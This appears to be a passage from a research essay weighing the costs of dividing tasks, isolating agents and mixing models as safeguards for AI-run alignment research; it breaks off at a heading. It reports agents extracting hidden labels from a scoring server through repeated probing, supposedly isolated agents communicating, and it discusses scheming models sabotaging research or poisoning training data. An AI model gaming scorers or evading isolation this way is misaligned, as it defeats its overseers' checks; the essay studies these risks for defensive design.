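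Nine models first did the whole job themselves. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, scored 27% overall, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 89%. Ordinary code then identified the objects and chose the operation whenever the request was unambiguous. The smallest model's score rose to 85%, but Fable's rose only to 90%. The smallest model's run time also fell from 92 seconds to 11. Of the five tasks, only naming objects still clearly depended on model size, with scores from 67% to 100%.

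Results for the stronger models were mixed. With the code in place, all nine models got the operation right 86% of the time, but six of them had scored at least 95% when they chose it themselves. The code made up for this mainly by identifying objects more reliably than any model did. The evidence is thin, because each task had only 9 to 22 test items and the single-author study covers one kind of software.

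Where it works, this form of division is attractive for safety because ordinary code has no aims of its own. But someone has to write and maintain the code, and if a model writes it, people must check it for sabotage. Gowda's system also relies on people to name the objects in advance. Producing such names was the only task the code could not simplify.

### When dividing a task pays

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) proposes a mathematical model that can reconcile these results. A single agent on a long task keeps everything it has read and written in its context, the text it takes in before each step, and may make more mistakes as this text grows. A fresh agent avoids these mistakes by starting from a short summary, but the summary may omit something it needs. In this model, dividing the task improves accuracy only when an overloaded context would reduce accuracy more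 than the handoffs between agents do.

To make losses add up, Anchan and Sen measure the loss at a step as minus the natural logarithm of its chance of success. When failure is rare, this is almost the same as the chance of failure. If a task has *L* steps and a fresh agent does each one, division wins when

sum over steps 2 to *L* of (loss with the full context − loss with a fresh context) > (*L* − 1) × *d*

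where *d* is the loss at one interface. If a model works just as well with a full context, the left side cannot be positive, and dividing the task never helps, however long it is. In the puzzle with a million moves, the left side is enormous because a single agent is almost certain to fail, while *d* is almost zero. The mathematics problems that Bu and colleagues used are at the other extreme. They are short enough that context causes little trouble, but the interfaces drop a lot.

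Anchan and Sen illustrate the condition with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose the numbers to be plausible. The instructions take 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The loss at each step is 0.002 plus 0.005 per thousand tokens in the context, and each interface adds 0.02.

A fresh agent that reads the instructions, a summary and one transaction has 1,700 tokens in its context and a loss of 0.0105, whereas a single agent working through the whole ledger has a loss of 0.017 at the fifth transaction and 0.051 at the twenty-second. Averaged over steps 2 to *L*, the single agent's extra loss is 0.001*L* − 0.0015. The break-even point is an extra loss of 0.02, which the single agent first exceeds when the ledger has 22 transactions. On shorter ledgers, it does better than a chain of agents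 that each handle one transaction.

But agents don't have to be replaced after every step. With these numbers, the best arrangement for a long ledger is a fresh agent every four or five transactions. The table shows the chance of getting the whole ledger right under the same assumptions.

| Transactions | One agent throughout | A fresh agent for every transaction | A fresh agent for every five |
|---|---|---|---|
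| 5 | 94% | 88% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 5% | 16% |

The last two columns are the relevant ones for compartmentalization. A developer with no security concerns will also divide its tasks wherever that helps, so the gain from division is not a benefit of compartmentalization. The restriction does harm only when it forces a finer or clumsier division than the developer would otherwise choose. On a ledger of 50 transactions, a rule that no agent may see more than one transaction cuts the chance of success from 41% to 22%. If the developer can check the result and start again, it needs on average about 4.5 attempts instead of 2.5.

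Anchan and Sen also tested their model on a real system by giving gpt-oss-20b ledgers in which some transactions referred to an earlier one only by its number. The agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note. One version worked through each ledger in a single conversation, while the other started a fresh agent every five transactions with a note from the previous one. The single agent failed at 2.7% of steps while its context was below 2,000 tokens and at 71% once it exceeded 36,000. It reached the correct final balance on 49 of 100 ledgers with 20 transactions, 4 of 100 with 50, and none with 100. The divided system did so on 64, 18 and 10 ledgers, respectively.

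This supports the claim that division helps on long tasks, but it doesn't test the claim that a single agent does better on short ones, because the model's predicted crossover was about 10 transactions and the shortest ledgers had 20. The loss at each interface was also very uncertain. The note was unusually easy to write, because references reached back at most twelve transactions and the instructions said to include the amounts of the last twelve. A researcher who writes a note halfway through a project usually doesn't know which details will matter later.

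### Tests on research and other long tasks

Comparisons of single agents with groups of agents mostly fit this account. *AgentRadio* (2026) summarizes a large comparison by Kim and colleagues, who tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks. On financial research, which splits into separate questions, a group with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On planning how to craft items in Minecraft, where each step depends on the ones before, every group scored 39.1% to 70.0% lower than a single agent. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents may hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time.

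Some gains from dividing a task may come from extra computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single agents did at least as well on questions that require combining several facts. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that a message between agents cannot contain more information about the task than the full context available to the agent that wrote it. This argument assumes that the single agent uses its context well, which agents fail to do on long ledgers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, cautions that the result covers only the models and reasoning tasks tested.

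The results of dividing a task depend heavily on who designs the division. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues of a task that hides investors' transactions in long price tables. GPT-5 scored 57.0% when it answered several times and took the most common answer. It scored 96.5% when an expert had divided the task among agents with narrow roles, while frameworks that divide tasks automatically gained at most 6.6 points. GPT-4o, an older model, hardly gained from the expert's division (22.1% to 22.6%), presumably because it failed at the individual steps. The expert's division raised the total running cost only from about $478 to $555, but these figures don't include the expert's time. A laboratory that compartmentalizes a new kind of research must pay for such a design before the research starts.

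There is less evidence on research itself. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) had AI agents improve machine-learning programs under controlled conditions. It compared a single agent, parallel agents whose results were later combined, and a team of specialist agents that passed work to one another before running it. The team's work broke down more easily because several agents wrote the same code, but the team was suited to restructuring programs in complex ways if it had enough computation. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, concludes that the number of agents matters less than whether the system checks the work at each interface and keeps a record that later steps can trace.

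Such a record would also serve the safety purpose. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that in a group of agents, one model's error can pass through several roles, and it can be hard to tell which component made an important choice. Without good records, a developer that discovers a compromised model might be unable to tell which results depended on it, and would have to discard nearly everything anyway.

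Better models seem to gain less from division. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair, a planner and an executor, on business software. With Claude Opus 4.6, both arrangements succeeded on about 79% of tasks, and the single agent was cheaper. With weaker models, the pair did modestly better, largely on harder tasks with several dependent steps. Anchan and Sen predict that single agents will handle longer tasks as models get better at using long contexts. If so, an unrestricted developer will divide its work less and less, and a rule that requires small steps will hold results further below what the best model could do alone. But the newest models in Bu and colleagues' study lost less at each interface than older ones did, so it is uncertain whether the overall loss from division will grow or shrink.

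### Which alignment research divides well

Some alignment research, such as grading ten thousand transcripts against a written rubric, resembles the million-step puzzle. Each grader needs only the rubric and one transcript, the grades don't depend on each other, and several graders can vote on the same transcript. Running a fixed set of tests on a new model is similar. Dividing such work should sacrifice little speed or capability as long as the rubric contains everything a grader needs to know. However, a grader who reads only one transcript can't notice a pattern across hundreds.

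Ordinary code can do other parts of the task, such as checking that no test data got into the training set, computing error rates or selecting the runs to report. A laboratory would probably want to use code for these jobs anyway. Having code select the runs would also remove one of the easier ways for a model to sabotage the work.

A long series of experiments is more like the ledger. After fifty training runs, an agent's context contains a great deal of old output, and a fresh agent with good notes may do better. Here a developer can compartmentalize at little cost if it places the interfaces where it would have started a fresh agent anyway. The danger is in the notes. An agent might record that run 31 failed but not that its loss curve had an odd shape, which turns out to matter at run 48. (Barring agents from sharing findings across projects causes a related loss.)

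In software testing, withholding the previous step's output improves the result. Bu and colleagues cite a study by Konstantinou and colleagues in which AI-written tests caught 25% of faults when the model wrote them alongside the code, but only 14% when it wrote them after the code. A developer could therefore give the tester the specification but not the code, which is good for security and apparently also for quality.

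Choosing an experiment and interpreting a surprising result look more like the mathematics problems. Much of the relevant information is about how things relate, such as which assumption a measurement depends on or why the team rejected a simpler explanation. A summary easily drops these connections, and nobody may notice. A developer can reduce the loss by having the model at each step record its assumptions and the reasons for its choices, just as the instruction about relationships helped in the mathematics pipelines. However, this makes the notes longer and lets each model see more, which partly undoes the restriction.

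People who work on alignment often object that its hardest problems can't be divided at all. This objection applies most clearly to conceptual research, which experiments can't settle. Suppose the question is whether a proposed training method would still work on a model that understood it was in training. One step might define what it means for the method to work, another might look for ways it could fail, and a third might judge how likely those failures are. But a newly discovered failure often shows that the definition was wrong, so the work returns to the first step. Each judgement also depends on the whole argument, which may be impossible to summarize adequately. If every model has to read the whole argument, dividing the task can still limit what each model decides, but not what it sees.

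The objection is plausible, but no experiment described here tested it. Bu and colleagues studied short problems with known answers, and the Minecraft plans involve dependent steps but no open questions. Some conceptual work can be divided. Mathematicians prove theorems using lemmas, and one mathematician can hand a lemma to another without losing anything because its statement is complete. Alignment researchers could work the same way wherever they can state an intermediate claim that precisely. Often they can't yet, because finding the right terms is a large part of the problem.

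Meyerson and colleagues suggest that models could also find the divisions, with some agents proposing how to split a task and others voting on the proposals. Their preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers were promising, but people already know how to divide that task. In alignment research, the models that split the task would have a great deal of influence over the result, and a compromised one could leave a crucial question out of every step. The developer would therefore need people or a more trusted model to decide on the division, and would have to let them see the whole problem.

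## The cost of isolating agents from one another

Isolation limits what an agent can learn from the rest of the laboratory, even if its task hasn't been divided and it knows the whole problem. The agent can miss connections to other projects, relearn old lessons and wait for permission to use the internet or the company's systems. These losses build up across projects and over months.

### Repeated experiments

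In an invented example, nine agents search 100 possible ideas, and each has time to try ten. If they can see each other's results, they avoid repetition and cover 90 ideas. If each picks ten at random without seeing the others' results, they cover 100 × (1 − 0.9^9), or about 61, and nearly a third of their experiments are repeats. To cover 90 ideas, each isolated agent would have to run about 23 experiments instead of ten, and the loss grows as the developer tries to search more thoroughly.

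Copies of one model probably do worse than this because they share the same preferences rather than choosing at random. In the extreme case, all nine would try the same ten ideas. The developer can prevent this by assigning each agent its own part of the list, which requires no communication between agents. But an isolated agent still won't hear about a result in another project that explains a strange one in its own. If one agent finds mislabelled examples in a dataset while another is testing a different method on the same data, the second may spend weeks studying an effect caused by the bad labels.

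### Nine agents that shared their findings

An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how research agents use each other's findings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label the training examples. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong one for a future AI more capable than they are. In the main test, the models judged which of two chat answers was better.

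The study scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best score − weak teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after training with the weak model's help, and the best score is what the same model achieves after training on correct labels. A value of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means it matches the best score. If the teacher scored 60% and the best score were 80% (invented figures), a student that scored 64.6% would have recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that scored 79.4% would have recovered 0.97.

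Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000 for computation and model use.

Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed environment where it could run code without disturbing the others. It could also post findings to a shared forum, read the other agents' posts, and exchange code with them. Wen and colleagues report no group that worked without sharing, so the study doesn't show how much of the 0.97 depended on sharing.

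It does offer some evidence about how to share. During development, Wen and colleagues tried three arrangements. Two of them let agents query a central database, either by keyword or through a search tool. The third copied every finding into each agent's sandbox, and it worked best. With a database, the agents found only what they thought to look for, but with all the findings at hand they came across useful results they wouldn't have known to request. A need-to-know rule is like the database but stricter, since an agent must think of the question and then justify asking it. (This comparison comes from development logs, and the researchers did not validate it at full scale.)

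The cost of isolating agents also depends on what they can still share. Wen and colleagues considered automated searches that choose the next idea only from the scores of earlier ones. If an idea scores badly because training became unstable, such a search may abandon the whole approach, while an agent that can read the training log might fix one setting and try again. Agents in separate compartments would have the same disadvantage as the search if they exchanged only scores.

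### Different starting points and fixed workflows

In the main experiment, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that examine a model's internals. When nine agents started without directions, they soon settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They progressed more slowly and recovered less of the gap, although still almost three times as much as the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

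Wen and colleagues saw similar crowding when they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the research began. This suggests that the crowding comes from the model's preferences, though the forum may have caused it by drawing agents toward whatever was already working. If the model is the cause, isolated copies would crowd together too, and none could see the overlap. Giving each agent a different direction takes almost no effort and works with or without isolation, so a developer that isolates its agents should do it.

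In development runs, agents that had to propose ideas, write a plan, write code, test it briefly and then run the full training did worse than agents with no set workflow. The fixed sequence pushed them from a plan straight into a resource-intensive experiment, while agents that could choose their own steps began with a small test of the assumption their idea depended on. This is a problem for isolation because permissions are easiest to manage when the developer knows in advance what each agent will do.

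Wen and colleagues did try to keep the correct labels from the agents by having them send predictions to a server that returned only a score. Some agents recovered labels anyway by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. Limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and continued the tricks. Making such a channel safe may therefore restrict it too much for the research. A developer can also accept the drawbacks of isolation without achieving it, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when supposedly isolated agents communicated with one another.

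These results come from a problem that Anthropic chose because a computer could score every attempt, which is unusual in alignment research. The methods also transferred unevenly. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on a mathematics dataset but 0.47 on a coding dataset, and the second-best made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, they found no significant improvement. Anthropic suggests letting agents test their ideas on several domains and datasets as they work. A developer that confines each agent to one dataset can't do this and may get more findings that hold only for that dataset.

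### Whether research needs memory and wide access

People who work on AI security disagree about how much access research agents need. Some think short-lived agents with narrow access can do most of the work. Software companies already restrict their human engineers' access and usually have one person review what another has written, even though engineers would work faster with full control of every system. Agents should tolerate such rules better than people do, because they can read the documentation of an unfamiliar system very quickly and won't quit over having to request permission many times for the same small step.

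The opposing view is that agents need roughly the access of an employee. An agent looking for the cause of a strange result can't predict which files it will need, and whenever it reaches one it can't open, a person has to decide whether to grant access. Giving one agent the whole job is also simpler and cheaper, so a developer in a hurry will be tempted to do that.

Waiting for human approval slows fast agents proportionally more than it slows human staff. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* considers a scenario in which a company runs 200,000 agents that think 30 times as fast as people. If a task involved only thinking, such an agent would finish in eight minutes what takes a person four hours. A half-hour wait for one approval would bring the agent's time to 38 minutes, almost five times as long, but would lengthen the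 person's task by only an eighth. The agent could do something else in the meantime, but the company's output would then depend on how many requests its staff can review. Automatic rules could handle routine requests, though probably not the unusual ones that research produces.

Separating agents also takes more computing power. Redwood Research points out that companies often accept slower computation to save their researchers' time. For instance, people repeatedly rebuild separate software environments so that they don't break each other's work. If agents made labour plentiful and computing power the main constraint, a company would have a reason to run many of them on the same machine and let them coordinate. Tracing how information passed between them would then be much harder. Even agents that can't send each other messages can learn something from how others use a shared processor or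 memory. The company can prevent this by reserving part of the hardware for each agent, but some of that hardware will then sit idle.

The essay distinguishes agents that only submit jobs to the company's computers, as ordinary researchers do, from agents that also rewrite the software that schedules jobs and enforces permissions. Letting agents rewrite that software is much more dangerous because a bad agent could remove the barriers. Redwood Research guesses that most gains in training efficiency would come from code that doesn't affect security. If so, a developer could keep agents away from the most sensitive software and lose relatively little. Redwood Research also expects agents to handle fine-grained permissions with fairly little effort, which supports the case for narrow access.

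It is harder to settle whether agents need long experience in one laboratory. An employee with two years there knows which results nobody trusts and which code breaks under load, and much of this is never written down. Agents might replace such experience with notes and a very long context, or some work might require an agent that learns over months. In Anthropic's experiment, all nine agents posted their findings on the forum, and each could read what the others had posted. The results suggest that an agent doesn't need long personal experience if it can read a good shared record, at least on a five-day problem with a clear score. But strict isolation would remove that record. Wen and colleagues expect the logs of failed attempts to be valuable in themselves, because they save the next researcher from repeating the same failures.

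A reasonable compromise is to let agents read widely but change very little shared code or data. Reading prevents repeated work and allows unexpected connections, while write access lets one bad agent damage other projects directly. A bad agent could still post false findings that others then rely on, so the developer would have to record what each agent read as well as what it produced. The developer would also have to keep sensitive material, such as details of its monitoring, out of the shared record.

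### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

During the Second World War, the United States restricted information among its own scientists while it tried to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project from September 1942, wrote in his memoir that every member thoroughly understood his own part of the effort, "that, and nothing more" (quoted in Isegoria, *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his*, 2025). According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Borpujari (2021) adds that many workers learned from President Truman's radio announcement what they had been making.

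The security argument for this policy is that people can betray only what they know. In *Los Alamos From Below*, his recollections of working at the bomb laboratory, Feynman mentions borrowing a car from his friend Klaus Fuchs, who was using it to carry secrets away. At the same laboratory, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly scientific meetings because he considered them essential for solving difficult problems. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, writes that General Groves thought the scientists' work crucial but only one of the project's many critical components. A factory worker can turn a dial correctly without knowing what the factory makes, but a physicist looking for a new method might need to know.

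The physicist Leo Szilard thought that the restrictions had delayed the bomb. Szilard (1944), in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, prepared his complaint for Vannevar Bush, who had directed the research before the army took over. His best example concerns two groups at Columbia University: he and Enrico Fermi studied how uranium splits, while Harold Urey worked on separating the explosive isotope. From autumn 1940, a ban on free discussion kept the groups from talking enough. Szilard and Fermi had made the necessary measurements, but neither group realised that the separated isotope would make a small bomb possible. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects, worked this out, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

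If Szilard's account is right, this is a clear case of a missed connection, but the delay lasted at most from autumn 1940 to mid-1941, before Groves was in charge. Szilard also believed that the restrictions had kept scientists from inventing better ways to separate uranium, though he admitted that nobody could say what they would otherwise have discovered. The memo describes other delays, of four and five months, but attributes them mainly to managers who overruled or didn't consult the scientists.

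Szilard also describes what his colleagues called the question-and-answer game. Engineers at du Pont, which was building the reactors, might ask the Chicago scientists how far apart two reactors had to be for safety. Knowing nothing else about the decision, the scientists would make the most pessimistic assumptions and answer ten miles. Asked to balance safety against labour, materials and time, they would have given a very different answer. An AI agent asked only about a safety margin could easily be too cautious in the same way, and nobody would count its answer as a mistake.

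Isolation also put the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in danger without anyone there realizing it. The workers were separating uranium without knowing how a bomb worked, and Feynman recalls that they never managed to measure their product correctly from written instructions. When the physicist Emilio Segrè got permission to visit, he found them moving uranium solution around and planning to handle the purified material the same way. The army had calculated that the plant would never hold enough uranium to explode, but it didn't know that water slows neutrons, which greatly reduces the amount needed for a dangerous reaction. An officer wanted Feynman to give the plant only a set of rules, but Feynman insisted that people couldn't follow rules they didn't understand. A colonel agreed, and the engineers then redesigned the plant.

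### Why the computing group sped up

The most striking figures come from Feynman's story about the people who ran the punch-card machines at Los Alamos. They processed numbers for months without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. Feynman took over the group and got permission to tell them that they were calculating the energy of a bomb. They became enthusiastic, worked at night without supervision and invented better procedures. The group then finished nine problems in three months, which Feynman calls nearly ten times as fast. (The exact ratio is nine.)

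Historical research supports the increase in output but makes its cause less certain. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, puts the group's output at less than one simulation a month before the change and 12 between April and July 1945, or three a month. But he attributes a major part of the speedup to running up to three problems at once, with cards of different colours. If this alone tripled the output, everything else together would account for another factor of about three. Running problems at the same time would not have made any single one finish sooner, and when the laboratory urgently needed one result, Feynman's group set the other problems aside.

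The group had also begun using faster multiplying machines in November 1944, and in January 1945 Feynman replaced a leader who, by his account, had become so fascinated by the machines that he stopped supervising the work. Neither change had an immediate effect, since the group completed nothing in March. But the timing of the briefing is not independent evidence that it caused the improvement, because Archer says only that it "probably" took place in April, and he appears to infer this from the lack of results in March.

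The briefing may still have mattered a great deal, because some of the new procedures required understanding the calculations. When the operators found an error in a deck of 50 cards, they used to go back and repeat the work. Then they noticed that an error spread only to neighbouring cards with each cycle, so they recomputed about ten cards around it and caught up with the main deck. Operators who knew only which card went into which machine would have been less likely to think of this. The briefed operators may also have helped invent the method of running several problems at once, in which case the briefing contributed to that gain too.

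Recollections like these are weak evidence about the size of the cost. Feynman told his story decades later, about a group he led, and it survived partly because it is a good story. Someone who explained the purpose to a group and saw no change would have had little reason to remember it. There was also no comparison group that had the same machines, leader and procedures but wasn't told the purpose.

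Szilard wrote his memo at the time, but he was arguing that scientists should have more influence, and he and Groves were enemies. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves once drafted a letter proposing to intern him for the rest of the war. Szilard was also sometimes wrong about the technology. He gave du Pont's water-cooled reactors hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time, and they later made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The project succeeded under restrictions, but nobody knows how much sooner it would have succeeded without them.

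Part of the computing group's improvement probably came from the morale boost of knowing what the work was for, but an AI agent doesn't need that motivation to work long hours. Knowing the purpose can even make an agent perform worse, as when OpenAI's Astra completed less of a task that was presented as safety research. The benefit of understanding is more likely to apply to agents, because an agent that knows what a calculation is for can recognise an absurd answer or find a shortcut. Hiding the purpose may also be difficult, since a capable model can often guess it from the code and data it needs for the task.

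Groves couldn't make a physicist forget a secret, but a developer can show an agent another project's findings for a single task and then end the session. If the agent can't leave notes for its successors, the developer gets some of the benefit of open discussion without a lasting leak. But the next agent starts without anything the first one learned and has to read the same findings itself.

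## The cost of using different models together

Isolation can't protect against a flaw that every agent already has. Using different models is meant to solve this, but it helps only to the extent that the models fail independently.

### What independence would buy

Suppose a developer has ten equal projects that don't build on one another, and every available model has a 5% chance of being compromised (these figures are invented). If one model does everything, the developer has a 5% chance of losing all ten projects. If ten models do one project each and fail independently, the developer has a 40% chance of losing at least one project, about a 1% chance of losing more than two, and about a one in ten trillion chance of losing all ten. The expected loss is half a project either way.

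Independence matters even more when several safeguards protect the same piece of work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a set of techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If ten such techniques are independent and an accident happens only when all of them fail, the risk is one in ten billion. But if the same cause makes all ten fail together, the risk is 10%, which is higher than the 1% risk of using the single technique.

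### Why different models share errors

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research by AI agents could badly mislead a developer about safety even if none of the agents is scheming. To decide whether its next model is safe, the developer has to combine many uncertain results into one estimate, which is hard because the uncertainties aren't independent. The agents share weights, training data and training methods, and if they learned from the same reward model, they inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases, and research projects often rest on the same assumptions and methods.

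Their example is ten papers that each offer evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that might all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the developer initially believes there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. Ten independent papers would reduce that chance to about 0.02%. If the shared theory means the ten papers provide only as much evidence as one, the chance would still be about 11%.

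Using ten different models to write the papers would not fix this, because the theory would be the same. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes a similar point with a simulation of three reviewers deciding by majority vote. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they reached an unsafe decision 97.3% of the time. Replacing them with different models reduced this only to 96.8%, while giving them separate evidence reduced it to 6.7%. The researchers programmed how the reviewers fail, so the figures reflect their assumptions, but the logic applies to real research. A developer that wants independent checks may have to pay for separate datasets and methods as well as separate models.

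Bowkis and colleagues add that the dependence between results can change suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at the same time.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. After accounting for accuracy and other shared features, coming from the same company raised this agreement by only 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and about 7 on a larger one. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies, which reduces the benefit to a developer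 of combining the best models available.

Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven frontier systems difficult medical cases. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The benchmark consists of unusual cases, so these results probably overstate the overlap in routine work, but safety research also has many unusual cases.

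Kohli's study of AI judges, models that grade text or other models' answers, turns the correlation into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, then

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, two judges are worth 1.4 independent ones, three are worth 1.7, and no number of judges would be worth as many as 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent ones.

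Some pairs of models are more independent than others, and a developer may be able to find them with little effort. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how much smaller two models' answers became when a program compressed them together, since answers that share many patterns compress well. They adjusted this measure for how often each character appeared, then compared it with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models instead of similar ones might therefore roughly halve the shared failure above chance, though they did not test whether groups chosen this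 way do better work.

Results are similar for writing code, which is much of an AI researcher's work. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, combined the programs in groups of three or five, and took each group's majority output. Groups that mixed models gained only 44% of the reliability that independent failures would have given them, while groups from a single model gained about 25%. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest values a problem allows.

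Unclear or difficult instructions can cause the same error in unrelated models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-launch program and often failed on the same inputs. In the new experiment, AI agents from several vendors wrote 48 working versions. Across a million test cases, two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Among pairs of programs from different agents that both had failures, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. Taking a vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131.

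These measurements depend partly on how much agreement researchers expect by chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the measured excess can change drastically depending on which models and questions researchers choose and how they account for question difficulty. This matters less for a research team than for a theory of why models agree. If every model misses a flaw in an experiment, the team has the same problem whether the flaw was hard to see or the models missed it because of their shared training data.

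A more serious limitation is that all these studies measured mistakes, whereas the main worry is scheming. Two models may both have learned to deceive even if they make different mistakes, and misreading the same X-ray doesn't mean they have the same aims. The measurements are therefore good evidence about unnoticed flaws but only weak evidence about whether different models would scheme together.

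### When a mixture adds danger

*The Case for Mixed Deployment* considers a developer that has several models and can't be sure that any of them is honest. The developer could run many copies of the model it trusts most, or divide the work among all its models, which the essay calls mixed deployment. Using only the most trusted model gives the best chance that no AI is scheming, while mixing models gives the best chance that at least some are not.

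According to the essay, the choice depends on whether a few honest models can prevent more harm than a few schemers can cause. An honest model could point out a backdoor in another's code, reveal abilities that the others hide in tests, or preserve records before a schemer deletes them. But a single schemer might steal confidential data, poison the training data of later models, or sabotage research. For some ways of dividing the work, corrupting 5% of it might be enough to sabotage the research. The essay favours mixing models because it judges that the honest minority will probably matter more, though it lists research sabotage among the strongest considerations against mixing.

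A later formula makes the argument more exact:

risk = *p* × *c* × (1 − *e*)^*n* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *e*^*n*

Here *p* is the chance that the training shared by all the models tends to produce schemers, and *c* is the chance of catastrophe if every model is scheming. Each model independently departs from the shared tendency with probability *e*, scheming when it would otherwise be honest or the reverse. The exponent *n* describes how the danger grows with the share of schemers. Halving that share halves the danger if *n* is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if *n* is 2. The formula assumes there are enough models that the share of schemers is close to its expected value.

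The table shows the risk for *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5, which are invented values.

| Chance of departing, *e* | *n* = 0.5 | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 | *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all models alike) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.085 | 0.073 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.047 |

If *n* is 2, raising *e* from 0 to 0.2 reduces the risk from 0.10 to its minimum of 0.08. By 0.4, the benefit has disappeared. If *n* is 1, the same increase from 0 to 0.2 raises the risk to 0.16, so the extra work of running many different models would make the developer less safe.

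The risk rises because the formula makes diverse models less trustworthy on average. When the shared training is probably good, most departures from it are for the worse. With *e* at 0.2, the expected share of schemers goes up from 20% to 32%. If a developer could instead find many models that each had a 20% chance of scheming, independently of the others, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.2^*n*. That is 0.10 when *n* is 1, the same as for copies of one model, and only 0.02 when *n* is 2. Mixing in models that are equally trustworthy is therefore much better than mixing in worse ones for the sake of variety. (If *n* is below 1, even equally trustworthy models add danger.)

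The essay's example shows how a shared cause limits the benefit of mixing models. A developer has one trusted model and nine suspicious ones. There is a 20% chance that all ten scheme and a 20% chance that none do. Otherwise, the trusted model schemes with probability 10% and each of the others with probability 20%. If the danger grows very steeply with the share of schemers (*n* = 5), using only the trusted model leads to catastrophe 26% of the time, compared with about 20% for the best mixture. No mixture can do better than 20%, because mixing doesn't help when all ten scheme. If the danger is proportional to the share of schemers, the same mixture raises the risk from 26% to about 31%.

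For research, the value of *n* depends on how the developer arranges the work. If each model has its own project and none checks another's, a bad model spoils only its own share and *n* is about 1. If models build on one another's results, one bad model near the beginning can ruin everything after it, and *n* is probably lower. Honest models that check the others' work raise *n*. A commenter on *The Case for Mixed Deployment* suggests measuring this in an experiment. If an honest and a dishonest model each take half of the actions, mixing them is better than picking one of them at random only if their combined risk is less than half that of the dishonest model alone. The commenter thought a powerful honest model could substantially improve monitoring, but was unsure whether that would be enough to halve the risk.

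### What a mixture costs in work

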